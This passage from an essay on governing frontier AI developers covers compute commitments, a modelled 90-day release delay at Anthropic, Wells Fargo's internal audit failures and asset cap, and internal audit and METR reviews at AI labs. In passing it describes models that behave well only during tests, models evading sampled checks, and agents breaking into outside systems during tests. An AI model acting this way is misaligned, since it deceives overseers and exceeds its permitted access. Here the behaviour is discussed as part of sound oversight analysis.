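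The companies that build data centres also depend on long commitments, because they borrow against the tenant's promise to pay and their lenders want a contract that the tenant cannot easily leave. The terms that make the building possible to finance also restrict the tenant's future boards.

Outside investors have been less predictable. They sold AI companies' shares in April when they heard about OpenAI's missed targets, and 理财方法集 reported that OpenAI later cut the target for a funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion. But they put $91.6 billion into Anthropic's public offering days after it had disclosed $900.9 billion of commitments, probably because of its growth. On this evidence, investors restrain spending when they doubt that sales will cover it and otherwise supply the money, whether or not the models are safe.

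### A 90-day delay at Anthropic

*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), a commentary in Fortune, proposed that before AI company boards approve a launch, they have the finance chief model a 90-day delay, including which computing bills would continue and what would happen to cash, financial forecasts and pay. Sharma argued that a company needs the money to sustain a pause as well as the authority to order one.

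This test can be roughly applied to Anthropic using its published figures. Anthropic could keep selling its existing models during a delay, so the main danger is that customers would switch to a rival's newer one. The central case below assumes that Anthropic loses a quarter of its third-quarter sales. It treats 90 days as one quarter and counts a quarter of the $70.7 billion of commitments due within a year as a cost. It then adds the third quarter's operating costs, excluding both stock-based pay and the expense of matching employees' donations. Those operating costs already include computing, so the calculation counts much of the computing bill twice and overstates the damage.

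| Billions of dollars | Sales unchanged | A quarter of sales lost | No sales at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 17.0 | 12.7 | 0 |
| Committed bills | 17.7 | 17.7 | 17.7 |
| Operating costs, partly double-counted | 14.5 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| Shortfall | 15.2 | 19.5 | 32.2 |
| Shortfall as a share of available funds | 6% | 7% | 12% |

Anthropic had about $264 billion available. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had $146.6 billion at the end of September, including an unused credit line. The public offering and the sale to the seven companies added $117.6 billion before fees. Even if Anthropic had sold nothing for three months, it would have used only about an eighth of the total. It could also have saved money by letting some short-term computing contracts lapse.

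A shortage of cash would therefore not prevent a 90-day delay, and neither would the contracts, but the contracts make a lasting loss of customers much more dangerous. After the first year, Anthropic's commitments through 2030 average about $117 billion a year. Its third-quarter sales were $68 billion at an annual rate, so they would have to grow by almost three-quarters to cover those bills. If a quarter of its customers' spending never came back, the remaining sales would have to more than double. Anthropic could still do this if it kept growing as fast as it did in the third quarter, when sales rose 47% in three months.

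Competition is the tightest limit on delay. If sales had grown by another 47% in the quarter of the delay, they would have reached about $24.9 billion. In the central case they would be $12.7 billion, and the directors would have to explain the $12 billion gap to new shareholders. Anthropic already faces price pressure, since price cuts on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off its revenue growth in the third quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow frontier development on its own and expected other companies to join in. But Anthropic did postpone its next large training run in November, so competition does not rule out every delay.

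The result is probably similar at OpenAI, although the public figures are weaker. At the current burn rate, $100 billion in cash would last more than two years. Either company could try to resell capacity during a longer pause, but it might not get a good price, because in December The Information reported unsold servers and falling rental rates.

### What a spending limit can do

A useful limit on computing spending would cover what a company has promised to pay, because the company commits to the spending long before the bill arrives. For example, a board could require a special vote on any new contract while the fixed bills for the next 12 months exceed annualized current sales. Anthropic's fixed bills of $70.7 billion were already slightly above its annualized sales of $68 billion, so its directors would have had to vote on new contracts knowing this. They might well have approved more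 anyway, given how fast the company was growing. The limit would also need to cover contracts without a fixed price, or managers could avoid it by signing more of those.

A spending limit on computing contracts can slow a company down, because fewer chips mean fewer or smaller training runs. It also brings the decision to the board before the company signs, when directors can still ask for the right to postpone delivery if a model fails its safety tests. Suppliers would charge for that right, as they already do for short-term capacity. Without it, a company whose board halts a training run has to keep paying for the machines, and managers will want to use them.

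A spending limit does not distinguish dangerous training runs from safe ones, because two runs of the same length on the same machines cost about the same, even if one produces a model that is far better at hacking. A limit on large contracts would not have caught the internal tests in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic warned investors in November that it "may imminently meet" its safety framework's definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress. It could meet that definition without signing a new contract or exceeding its budget.

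A tight limit on computing spending could make a company less safe. Managers short of chips may cut safety research and testing first, since neither brings in revenue. The board can prevent this by reserving part of the computing for that work and having internal audit check that the safety teams receive it.

Computing contracts are also easier to enforce than a board's spending limit. A supplier can sue Anthropic or OpenAI over an unpaid computing bill, but if the directors raise their own spending limit, the business judgment rule would probably protect them from a shareholder lawsuit.

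## Wells Fargo: internal audit under sales pressure, and a regulator's cap on growth

In February 2018, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, capped the total assets of Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the United States. The cap came after thousands of employees had cheated to meet sales goals, many by opening accounts that customers had not asked for. For years, the bank's internal auditors had rated its controls over this kind of misconduct "Effective". The cap lasted more than seven years, and only the Federal Reserve, not the bank's directors, could lift it.

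### Sales goals and false accounts

Wells Fargo's retail division, the Community Bank, had more than 6,000 branches and gave staff sales goals for accounts, cards and other products. Some managers called their subordinates several times a day to check on sales. Employees who fell short feared for their jobs, and some opened accounts or moved money without customers' consent.

In September 2016 Wells Fargo settled with the city of Los Angeles and two federal agencies. It paid $185 million in penalties for opening 1.5 million accounts and issuing 565,000 credit cards without consent, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017). Value the Markets' *Fed lifts restrictions placed on Wells Fargo in 2018* gives a later figure of roughly 3.5 million accounts. These numbers are estimates, and lawyers for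 former executives have criticised the method behind them. The number of employees dismissed for sales misconduct is firmer, at about 5,300 between January 2011 and March 2016.

Wells Fargo's independent directors hired a law firm to investigate, and it interviewed 100 people and searched more than 35 million documents. The resulting *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) blamed the bank's sales goals and managers' pressure on staff to meet them.

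The bank's own investigators had reached much the same conclusion in 2004. They wrote that employees felt they "cannot make sales goals without gaming the system" and recommended that the bank consider reducing or dropping the goals. Two competitors had cut dismissals by changing their incentives. The investigators sent their report to the chief auditor at the time and others, but the directors found no evidence that anyone passed it further up.

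### What the auditors tested

Wells Fargo's internal audit department had the formal independence that the three lines model requires. David Julian, chief auditor in the later years of the scandal, reported to the chair of the board's audit committee and regularly presented to directors. The department was also well staffed. Julian testified that its 2016 plan for sales practices involved 100,000 hours of work.

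The auditors mostly tested whether the bank caught and punished employees who broke the rules. In December 2013 they gave an "Effective" rating to the team that handled allegations of improper sales. They had checked that the team received allegations and responded to them, but had not reviewed individual cases or interviewed branch staff about why the misconduct was happening. They later said they were comfortable with the rating because the bank was finding violations, investigating them and dismissing the people responsible. But the dismissals, which peaked along with allegations in the same quarter as the rating, were also a sign that the misconduct was widespread.

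Suppose an auditor picks 100 complaints about false accounts and finds that the bank investigated every one and dismissed the guilty employees. The auditor correctly rates the complaints process effective. A second auditor picks 100 new accounts and asks the customers whether they wanted the accounts, and 15 say no. The first auditor could not have found this problem, because most of those 15 customers had never complained.

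The bank's records contained a similar warning. According to Wells Fargo's directors, the share of new accounts that received more than a trivial deposit fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. Customers may leave an account empty for innocent reasons, but a fall that large needed an explanation. Consultants calculated the figures for the directors' investigation, and the auditors could have asked for the same analysis years earlier.

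An audit of staff pay in 2012 had the same weakness. The auditors read the incentive plans and concluded that measures of customer service and sales quality balanced the rewards for selling. They did not ask branch staff how the plans worked in practice. One audit witness said that was a job for the first and second lines. The auditors also rated the Community Bank's culture "Strong" in 2013 and 2014, though they found culture a "squishy" thing to measure.

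Internal auditors at an AI developer could make the same mistake by confirming that staff had completed every required safety test without asking whether release deadlines had pushed staff towards easy tests.

### An audit without its main subject

The OCC, the federal regulator that also supervised JPMorgan, later brought charges against Julian and Paul McLinko, who ran the audits of the Community Bank. The OCC's *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) accepted a 2013 audit of the team overseeing sales conduct as enough coverage for that year. But it found that no audit from 2014 to 2016 had tested for sales misconduct in the branches, where most of the risk was. Julian had pointed the audit committee to two audits in 2014, but one covered telephone sales and the other online sales.

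A 2015 audit of how branches opened accounts was supposed to fill the gap. That June the OCC told the bank that its auditors were doing too little on sales practices. The bank promised a comprehensive approach and named McLinko as one of the executives responsible. In October McLinko approved removing sales practices from the audit. He did not tell Julian until March 2016. Until then, papers for the audit committee still described the audit's focus as "account opening and sales practices". Later papers mentioned only account opening, without explaining that the scope had changed.

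McLinko had become close to the people he audited. Before a meeting with Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the Community Bank, and Claudia Russ Anderson, its risk officer, he told his team he wanted the two executives to see audit as "more of a partner" than an auditor. He promised them no surprises in reports to the board's committees. He told Russ Anderson what he had discussed with the OCC, and her changes to a draft audit report were included in the final version.

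The auditors had information about the misconduct. In January 2013 the bank's head of investigations told one of McLinko's subordinates that his biggest concern was sales misconduct, much of which he linked to sales goals and pressure. The subordinate told McLinko, who did not recall telling Julian. Four days after the 2016 settlements, Julian wrote in an email that he would like to say his department had tested for such activity in the Community Bank, but "I don't think we did."

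### What the directors heard

The audit department's quarterly reports to the board's audit committee were 50 to 150 pages long, but before 2014 they mentioned sales misconduct only as one of several kinds of employee wrongdoing. The table compares what directors heard with what auditors or managers knew, based on the directors' report and the OCC's findings.

| Date | What directors heard | What auditors or managers knew |
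|---|---|---|
| Before 2014 | Sales misconduct was one of many staff offences | The head of investigations considered it his top concern |
| February 2015 | Audits of sales practices in 2014 had found nothing to report | No audit in 2014 had covered account opening in branches |
| May 2015 | An investigation had led to 230 dismissals | Dismissals and resignations over sales practices totalled 2,522 in 2013 and 2014 |
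| November 2015 | An audit would cover sales practices | McLinko had removed them from the audit in October |

The figure of 230 was accurate for one investigation, but the board's risk committee had asked for the total. A draft of the May 2015 presentation included an estimate that about 1% of the division's employees had lost their jobs over sales violations in 2013 and 2014. Managers deleted the estimate during a conference call, most likely because Russ Anderson argued that it was unreliable. At the May meeting, Julian told the committee that his auditors had found nothing systemic. The audit committee first received accurate annual totals in May 2016, and the directors learned of the 5,300 dismissals only from the September settlements.

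The directors' report presents the board as misled, and the evidence for this is strong. But two of the four directors who oversaw the investigation, Stephen Sanger and Enrique Hernandez, had been the lead independent director and the chair of the risk committee during the scandal, so they had some reason to be gentle with the board. The Los Angeles Times had reported on the misconduct in 2013, and by late 2015 Hernandez believed Tolstedt was minimising the problem. That December, he and Sanger told the chief executive, John Stumpf, that she could no longer lead the division effectively, but she kept the job until the following summer. In February 2016 the board's pay committee accepted Stumpf's recommendation to treat her like the other senior executives.

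Outsiders judged the board more harshly. Before the 2017 shareholder meeting, ISS, which advises investors on how to vote, opposed all 12 continuing directors. The Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) announced that the Fed had written to every director to confirm that the board had not met the Fed's expectations. The Fed also sent separate letters to Stumpf and Sanger about their own performance.

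### The auditors' defence

In January 2025 the acting comptroller, Michael Hsu, found that Julian and McLinko had been reckless and ordered them to pay $7 million and $1.5 million. They had argued that they met the professional standards of the Institute of Internal Auditors, and their expert witnesses agreed. Hsu replied that auditors at a large bank must also meet the OCC's stricter standards.

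Julian also argued that because the Community Bank was changing its controls, it made sense to monitor the changes and test the controls later. Waiting can be reasonable for a few months, but Hsu rejected ongoing change as a reason to leave a high-risk area untested for years. McLinko himself had testified that monitoring could not show whether the controls were effective.

Both men argued that directors already knew about the problem from other people, which was partly true. From early 2014, the bank's risk managers had ranked sales practices as a high risk in most of their quarterly reports to the board. But risk managers could not give directors the auditors' findings, and the auditors did not disclose how little they had tested. McLinko also argued that his senior managers were responsible for planning and carrying out audits, while Julian decided what to tell the board. Hsu thought this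 argument would leave McLinko responsible for almost nothing.

Julian and McLinko appealed to a federal court but settled before it ruled. In April 2025 the OCC (2025) announced penalties of $100,000 for Julian and $50,000 for McLinko, and orders governing their future conduct. Julian had earned more than $12 million from the bank between 2012 and 2016, so his penalty was less than 1% of that.

Hsu had ordered Russ Anderson to pay $10 million and banned her from banking, but the OCC dropped both penalties later in 2025 and the case ended without a payment, according to American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*. She maintained that Wells Fargo was no worse than other banks and that 5,300 dismissals came to less than one per branch per year. That rate is correct, but it includes only the employees the bank caught. She also said the OCC had given little attention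 to sales misconduct before Los Angeles sued the bank in May 2015.

Her lawyers said the settlement showed that the case never had merit. The retired OCC administrative judge who had heard it speculated that the agency expected to lose on appeal. The OCC insisted that all its actions were justified and pointed to more than $43 million in penalties from former executives, including $17.5 million from Stumpf. Tolstedt pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination.

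The auditors' cases are a weak precedent for personal liability. No appeals court decided whether their conduct was reckless, and the final penalties were small and came almost nine years after the scandal broke. The bank's insurance also paid the legal bills. An auditor might still fear years as a defendant, but that threat is remote compared with the immediate discomfort of giving a powerful executive a bad rating.

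### How the cap worked

The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* (2018) capped Wells Fargo's total assets, averaged over the current and previous quarters, at their level at the end of 2017. The Los Angeles Times' *Fed caps growth at Wells Fargo over sham accounts, other consumer abuses* (2018) put that level at $1.95 trillion. If assets averaged $1.92 trillion in one quarter, they could average up to $1.98 trillion in the next. The bank could still accept deposits and make loans, but once it reached the limit it had to shrink one business to expand another.

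To have the cap lifted, Wells Fargo had to do the following:

1. Submit plans to strengthen the board's oversight and the bank's management of compliance and operational risk.
2. Get the Federal Reserve's approval for the plans and put them into practice.
3. Pay for an independent review of the changes, by experts and on terms that the Federal Reserve had accepted.
4. Receive written confirmation that it had met every condition.

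The plans had to let staff who oversaw compliance and operational risk report directly to the board, independently of the businesses they checked. They also had to give directors enough information to judge whether those staff were effective, and make sure executives' pay reflected failures to control risk. Once the Federal Reserve approved the plans, the bank could not change them without permission. Every director had to sign the order, and the bank agreed to replace four of them by the end of 2018.

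The order set a deadline of 30 September 2018 for the first independent review, and Wells Fargo (2018) said it was confident of meeting the requirements. The Federal Reserve (2025) did not lift the cap until 3 June 2025, after examining the outside reviews and making its own assessment of the bank. It ended the rest of the order in March 2026, after a second independent review.

### What the cap cost and what it changed

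By a rough estimate, the cap was costing the bank almost $5 billion a year in lost profit by mid-2025. This assumes that the bank's assets would otherwise have grown by 3% a year, to about $2.4 trillion, nearly $500 billion more than the cap allowed, and that it would have earned an annual profit of 1% of assets. Even a tenth of that annual loss would exceed the $185 million penalties of 2016. The bank's shares surged when the cap ended, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Asset Cap Lifted by Fed, Paving Way for Growth* (2025).

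The 2016 settlements led Wells Fargo to abolish, within weeks, the sales goals that caused the misconduct, so that change was not a result of the cap on growth. Fixing the bank's oversight took longer, and in 2018 the Federal Reserve found that the bank had still not fully corrected weaknesses its supervisors had already identified. Once a bank has paid a fine, further delay adds nothing to the penalty. The cap kept Wells Fargo from growing until it finished the work, which gave directors and managers a lasting reason to do so.

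The cap put steady pressure on the bank but did not bring quick results, and it is uncertain how much of the improvement came from it. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, credited focused managers, strong board oversight and strict supervision in a statement quoted in Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025). The bank also had a new chief executive and was working through orders from other regulators, who issued some of them while the cap was in force, including one in 2022 over car loans and mortgages (Basil, 2025, *Wells Fargo takes another step forward as OCC terminates 2021 consent order*).

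The asset cap also did little to restrain the misconduct directly, because an empty account adds nothing to a bank's assets. The aviation regulator's cap on Boeing's production, by contrast, limited the activity that created the danger. The asset cap worked because growth mattered to Wells Fargo and the bank could not easily evade the limit. It already had to report its total assets. Unlike JPMorgan's managers in 2012, its executives could not raise the limit or change how it was measured, and the Federal Reserve decided whether the repairs were good enough.

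A regulator could similarly cap the computing power an AI developer uses for training, which matters to the developer's growth and is closer to the source of the risk. The developer would have to report how much it uses, and the regulator would need the legal power to check that figure and keep the cap in place for years if necessary.

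## Internal audit at frontier AI developers

Wells Fargo had a large internal audit department that did not test for the bank's worst problem. Frontier AI developers seem to be at an earlier stage, because none has publicly described an internal audit of its AI safety work. Researchers have proposed how to set one up, and an outside evaluator, METR, already does part of this work at Anthropic.

### The case for auditors who report to the board

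In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that internal auditors would tell directors how far to trust executives' reports. For example, a chief risk officer might report that a new model is safe to release, and an internal auditor could tell the board that the tests behind this conclusion were flawed.

Schuett gives several reasons why tests for dangerous abilities might be flawed. A developer may never have tested for a particular ability, or its test may poorly predict how the model behaves in real use. During training, the people who run the tests are often the people who built the model and want to release it. A model might also learn to behave well only during tests. Auditors could examine how the developer chose its tests, sit in on discussions of the results and challenge convenient interpretations.

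Internal auditors could also check whether staff follow the company's safety framework. When Schuett wrote, the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all included commitments to pause if safeguards were too weak for a model's capabilities. A pause is very expensive, so the people who judge the safeguards have a strong reason to find them good enough. An auditor who attends meetings and interviews staff might notice if those people are treating the assessment as a formality.

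Schuett would also make internal audit a contact point for whistleblowers. In his example, an engineer thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, but the research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. An auditor outside the management chain could take the case to the board without sensitive details leaving the company. Schuett acknowledges that internal auditors do not usually do this. The arrangement would also depend heavily on their discretion, which Wells Fargo's auditors did not always show.

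Schuett concedes that auditors would slow a developer down. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in that work, which could have delayed the release by more weeks or months. Executives also find informal ways to influence formally independent auditors, so he wants outside reviewers as well. Good auditors would be hard to hire because few people understand both auditing and AI.

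Schuett does not think these problems outweigh the benefits, and he calls internal audit an "obvious first step". His evidence comes from studies in other industries that have linked internal audit to better financial results and less fraud. It is uncertain whether these benefits would carry over to AI safety. The argument about directors is stronger. OpenAI's board in 2023 had nobody to check what executives told it, though Schuett says it is unclear what an internal audit function would have changed there.

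### How to set one up

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) breaks setting up internal audit into four practical choices: what to audit, who should audit it, how often, and what the auditors may see. It divides possible audits into three levels.

| Level | What the auditor checks | How quickly findings go out of date | Disruption to releases |
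|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests find dangerous abilities and filters block harmful answers | Quickly | High |
| System | Security, logging, monitoring and incident response | Less quickly | Medium |
| Governance | Who approves releases, and on what information | Slowly | Low |

Model audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they require scarce specialists and cannot show whether a thief could steal the model. System audits can borrow methods from ordinary IT auditing. They might find, for example, that the developer deletes chat logs before anyone can use them to investigate an incident. Governance audits are cheap but can miss technical failures completely. Equifax, a credit agency, had written policies for managing risk and handling incidents, but it left known software flaws unpatched, and attackers exploited them in 2017.

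Findings about governance probably won't last longest at an AI lab, although Gomez and colleagues expect them to because oversight structures seldom change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers five sets of changes since the previous report about six months earlier, including two updated capability thresholds and changes to how the company reviews the reports. An auditor would have to check which rules applied on the day of each decision.

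A developer can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm or combine the two. Employees know the systems and can examine confidential information without it leaving the company. But the public may not trust them, and those who come from the safety team need a cooling-off period so that they don't audit controls they designed. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, unless it also sells consulting services to the developer. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed team in which an employed chief audit executive brings in outside specialists. The arrangement can change as the company grows. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced its entire internal audit function in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

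Companies typically audit their riskiest areas once a year. At an AI lab, the findings could be out of date long before the next audit, because major new models appear roughly every 110 days. But a formal audit takes several weeks and distracts safety staff from their work, so Gomez and colleagues would reserve quarterly audits for the fastest-changing risks and the aftermath of incidents. They would handle surprises with unplanned reviews lasting six to eight weeks, and use software to check some controls continuously.

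In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous use, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Nobody had noticed the gap earlier. A gap of that length could open and close between two annual audits. A quarterly check of the classifiers might have found it within three months, and a continuous one much sooner.

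Auditors normally have a right to see everything they need. At an AI lab, this could include model weights, the files that make up a trained model. A thief could use them to run the model without safeguards. Policies and organisation charts are much safer to share, but they show only how the company is supposed to work. Auditors need interviews and incident records to learn whether staff follow the rules, and technical evidence such as logs and test results to assess the model or its security.

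Gomez and colleagues suggest ways to provide this evidence without handing it over, such as a closed computer environment that prevents copying. OpenAI gave Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, access to the hidden reasoning of two models for a limited time and at a limited rate. If auditors cannot see the technical evidence at all, they should tell the board that they can offer only limited assurance.

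### What developers disclose and what the law requires

Schuett found no sign of an internal audit function at any frontier AI developer, but he relied on public information from 2024 or earlier. Developers may have created one since without announcing it. Alphabet and Meta, as large listed companies, have internal auditors who report to their audit committees, but no public information shows that these auditors test AI safety frameworks. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 will bring annual assessments of its financial controls, but these assessments do not cover safety.

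The closest thing to a published internal audit also comes from Anthropic. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with reviews by METR and by two other employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger. Few companies would allow employees to publicly judge their colleagues' reasoning under their own names. But the two employees reviewed only one document, and there is no indication that they reported to the board, so their work was closer to a second-line challenge than to internal audit.

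Anthropic has disclosed more about its lapses than about who checks for them. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several that the company disclosed in August 2026. In one case, agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions, which is the kind of lapse a system-level audit should look for.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta declined to sign it when it came out in 2025. Under the Code's eighth commitment, signatories must make someone responsible for assuring the board, or a similar body, that the company is adequately managing systemic risk, which is roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Code gives an internal audit function as an example, but Gomez and colleagues note that developers can choose who does the work and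 how. Signatories are also expected to remind staff of their whistleblower policy every year and not to retaliate against people who report systemic risks to the authorities.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they use outside assessors and how internal governance ensures that staff follow the frameworks. It does not require an internal or external audit. It does require large developers to offer whistleblowers an anonymous internal channel, give anyone who uses it monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter.

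The channel is for employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. The engineer in Schuett's example might not qualify if their job was only to train models. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is about as much revenue as Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

### One audit from start to finish

Suppose the invented lab that wanted a $600 million computing cluster now has an internal auditor. The audit committee asks her whether every release in the past year received the approvals required by the lab's safety framework. Before a release goes live, the framework requires a completed report on the model's capabilities, another on its safeguards, a recommendation from the safety advisory group and a signed decision by the chief executive or a deputy.

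The auditor first decides what counts as a release. The framework covers any change that could give users more dangerous abilities, so she includes new models, updated versions and new tools. The lab revised its framework in July, so she judges earlier releases by the previous version.

Next she lists the year's releases, using the lab's server records rather than the safety team's register, because a team that skipped the approvals would probably not be in the register. The servers recorded 255 relevant changes during the year, but the register lists only 252. She finds the approvals for two of the missing releases filed under an old model name. The third release let an existing model run code on users' computers. The product team had thought of it as a feature, and it has no approvals.

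Incomplete lists also cause problems in practice. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff discovered the missing set, which contained a fourth incident, in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

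The register lists 252 releases. The auditor checks all 12 that are entirely new models and a random sample of 60 from the other 240. For each release she checks, she compares the dates on the four documents with the time the release went live. All 72 had their approvals in time.

Suppose that 5% of the lab's releases lacked an approval. A release picked at random would then pass the check with probability 0.95, and 60 in a row would pass with probability 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. Because a clean sample would be unlikely at that failure rate, the auditor can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 5%. In general, if there are no failures in n tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

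| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The formula assumes a very large number of releases. For only 240, the exact upper bound is 10 releases without an approval, or about 4%. If the auditor had found one failure among the 60, the formula's upper bound would have risen from 5% to about 8%.

Software could compare the dates for all 240 releases, so that part of the audit would not need sampling. Sampling is more useful where the auditor has to use judgement, such as when checking whether the people who signed had seen the test results. She therefore interviews some of them and looks at how long they took. If the advisory group approved every report within an hour and never asked for more evidence, all 60 approvals could be in order and still provide little assurance.

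The auditor reports the unapproved release to the audit committee and management. She recommends that the servers reject any release without an approval number, and management agrees to make the change within a month. Her audit came too late to stop this release, but the change should prevent others like it. Three months later she tests the new control by submitting a dummy release without a number.

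### Why clean samples say little about catastrophes

This method suits approvals because a lab makes many of them, each leaves a record, and the board can usually tolerate a low failure rate until the next audit. None of these conditions holds for catastrophes. If the invented lab got through all 255 releases without a catastrophe, the upper bound on its risk would be 1.2% per release, which is compatible with an average of three catastrophes a year. To show that the risk was below one in 10,000 per release, the lab would need about 30,000 releases without a catastrophe, which would take more than a century at its current rate.

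The formula also assumes that the next release will resemble past ones, but new models will be more capable than those in the sample. An attacker, or a model trying to avoid detection, may act only where the checks are weakest, and a random sample could easily miss this. An auditor can still test individual safeguards, for example by planting a false alarm to see whether staff respond in time. But she cannot use the results to calculate the chance that all the safeguards will fail together.

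### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments since October 2025. Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts with METR for the first of these reviews, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

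The reviews have sometimes led to changes. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that a section of an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then reviewed a planned revision and said it expected Anthropic to publish something similar. Google, Meta and OpenAI have also accepted some outside review by taking part, with Anthropic, in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined risks from the AI agents that developers use internally.

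In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) concluded that the claim was probably right as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. The main reason could soon stop applying, since Anthropic intends each new generation of models to be more capable.

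The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers could not establish much more because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they described their review as "relatively lightweight". An accountant could not give an audit opinion on a company's financial statements without seeing any of its records. Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or block its publication, though it did neither.

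METR has since gained much better access. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that on 15 October Anthropic announced it was giving six METR staff access to its internal tools and systems, on nearly the same terms as its own risk team. Anthropic gave up any veto over publication of their risk analysis.

With high access, METR reached a less reassuring conclusion about a different risk, AI automating AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which a board would want to hear from its own auditors.

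METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public cannot fully check METR's reasoning. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable safety concern, though the redactions also protect Anthropic's business. An internal auditor, by contrast, could show the directors all the evidence.

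Gyges (2026) argued in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to check Anthropic. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR's published criticism of Anthropic is some evidence that these ties have not silenced it. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank, unlike an AI developer, cannot take away its supervisors' access.

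### Would this have worked at Wells Fargo?

Wells Fargo already had much of what Schuett and Gomez and colleagues propose. Its audit department was well staffed, reported to directors and could have questioned branch employees, but this was not enough to expose the false accounts.

Board approval of the audit plan would not have been enough either. The bank's directors expected an audit of sales practices, but the executive in charge removed that subject without telling them. An AI lab's audit committee could prevent this by requiring its written consent before anyone drops a subject from a planned audit. Reports to the committee should also list the important controls that auditors have not tested.

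An audit that only checked whether safety tests at an AI lab were signed off would have the same weakness as Wells Fargo's audit of its complaints process. To learn whether release deadlines are weakening the tests, auditors would have to interview the testers in private and have specialists repeat some of the tests. Auditors who held shares in the lab would also face commercial pressure, because a delayed release could lower the share price. The audit committee could reduce that pressure by setting the auditors' pay itself and paying them in cash.

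Wells Fargo's managers would have found it harder to influence an outside evaluator with the right to publish than to influence their own auditors. But METR chooses its questions with AI risks in mind, and it might not notice that an audit committee was receiving misleading reports. Schuett recommends coordinating internal and external reviewers so that directors can see what no reviewer has covered.

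Wells Fargo's internal auditors also had a regulator supervising them, though its criticism did not keep sales practices in the audit. No regulator supervises an AI lab's internal auditors in this way. If executives win over the chief auditor, junior auditors, safety staff and outside evaluators are the most likely to notice, so the audit committee should regularly meet some of each without managers present.

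## Enron, FTX and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act: what accounting controls prevent

The directors of Enron, an energy trading company, were better informed than those of Wells Fargo, who received misleading reports about what the bank's auditors had tested. In February 1999 Enron's outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, told the audit committee that some of the company's accounting was at the edge of acceptable practice. The committee changed nothing, and over the next 20 months the board waived the company's conflict-of-interest rule three times for its finance chief, Andrew Fastow. Enron, then the seventh-largest listed company in the United States, went bankrupt in December 2001. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which still governs financial controls at American listed companies.

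### Three waivers for the finance chief

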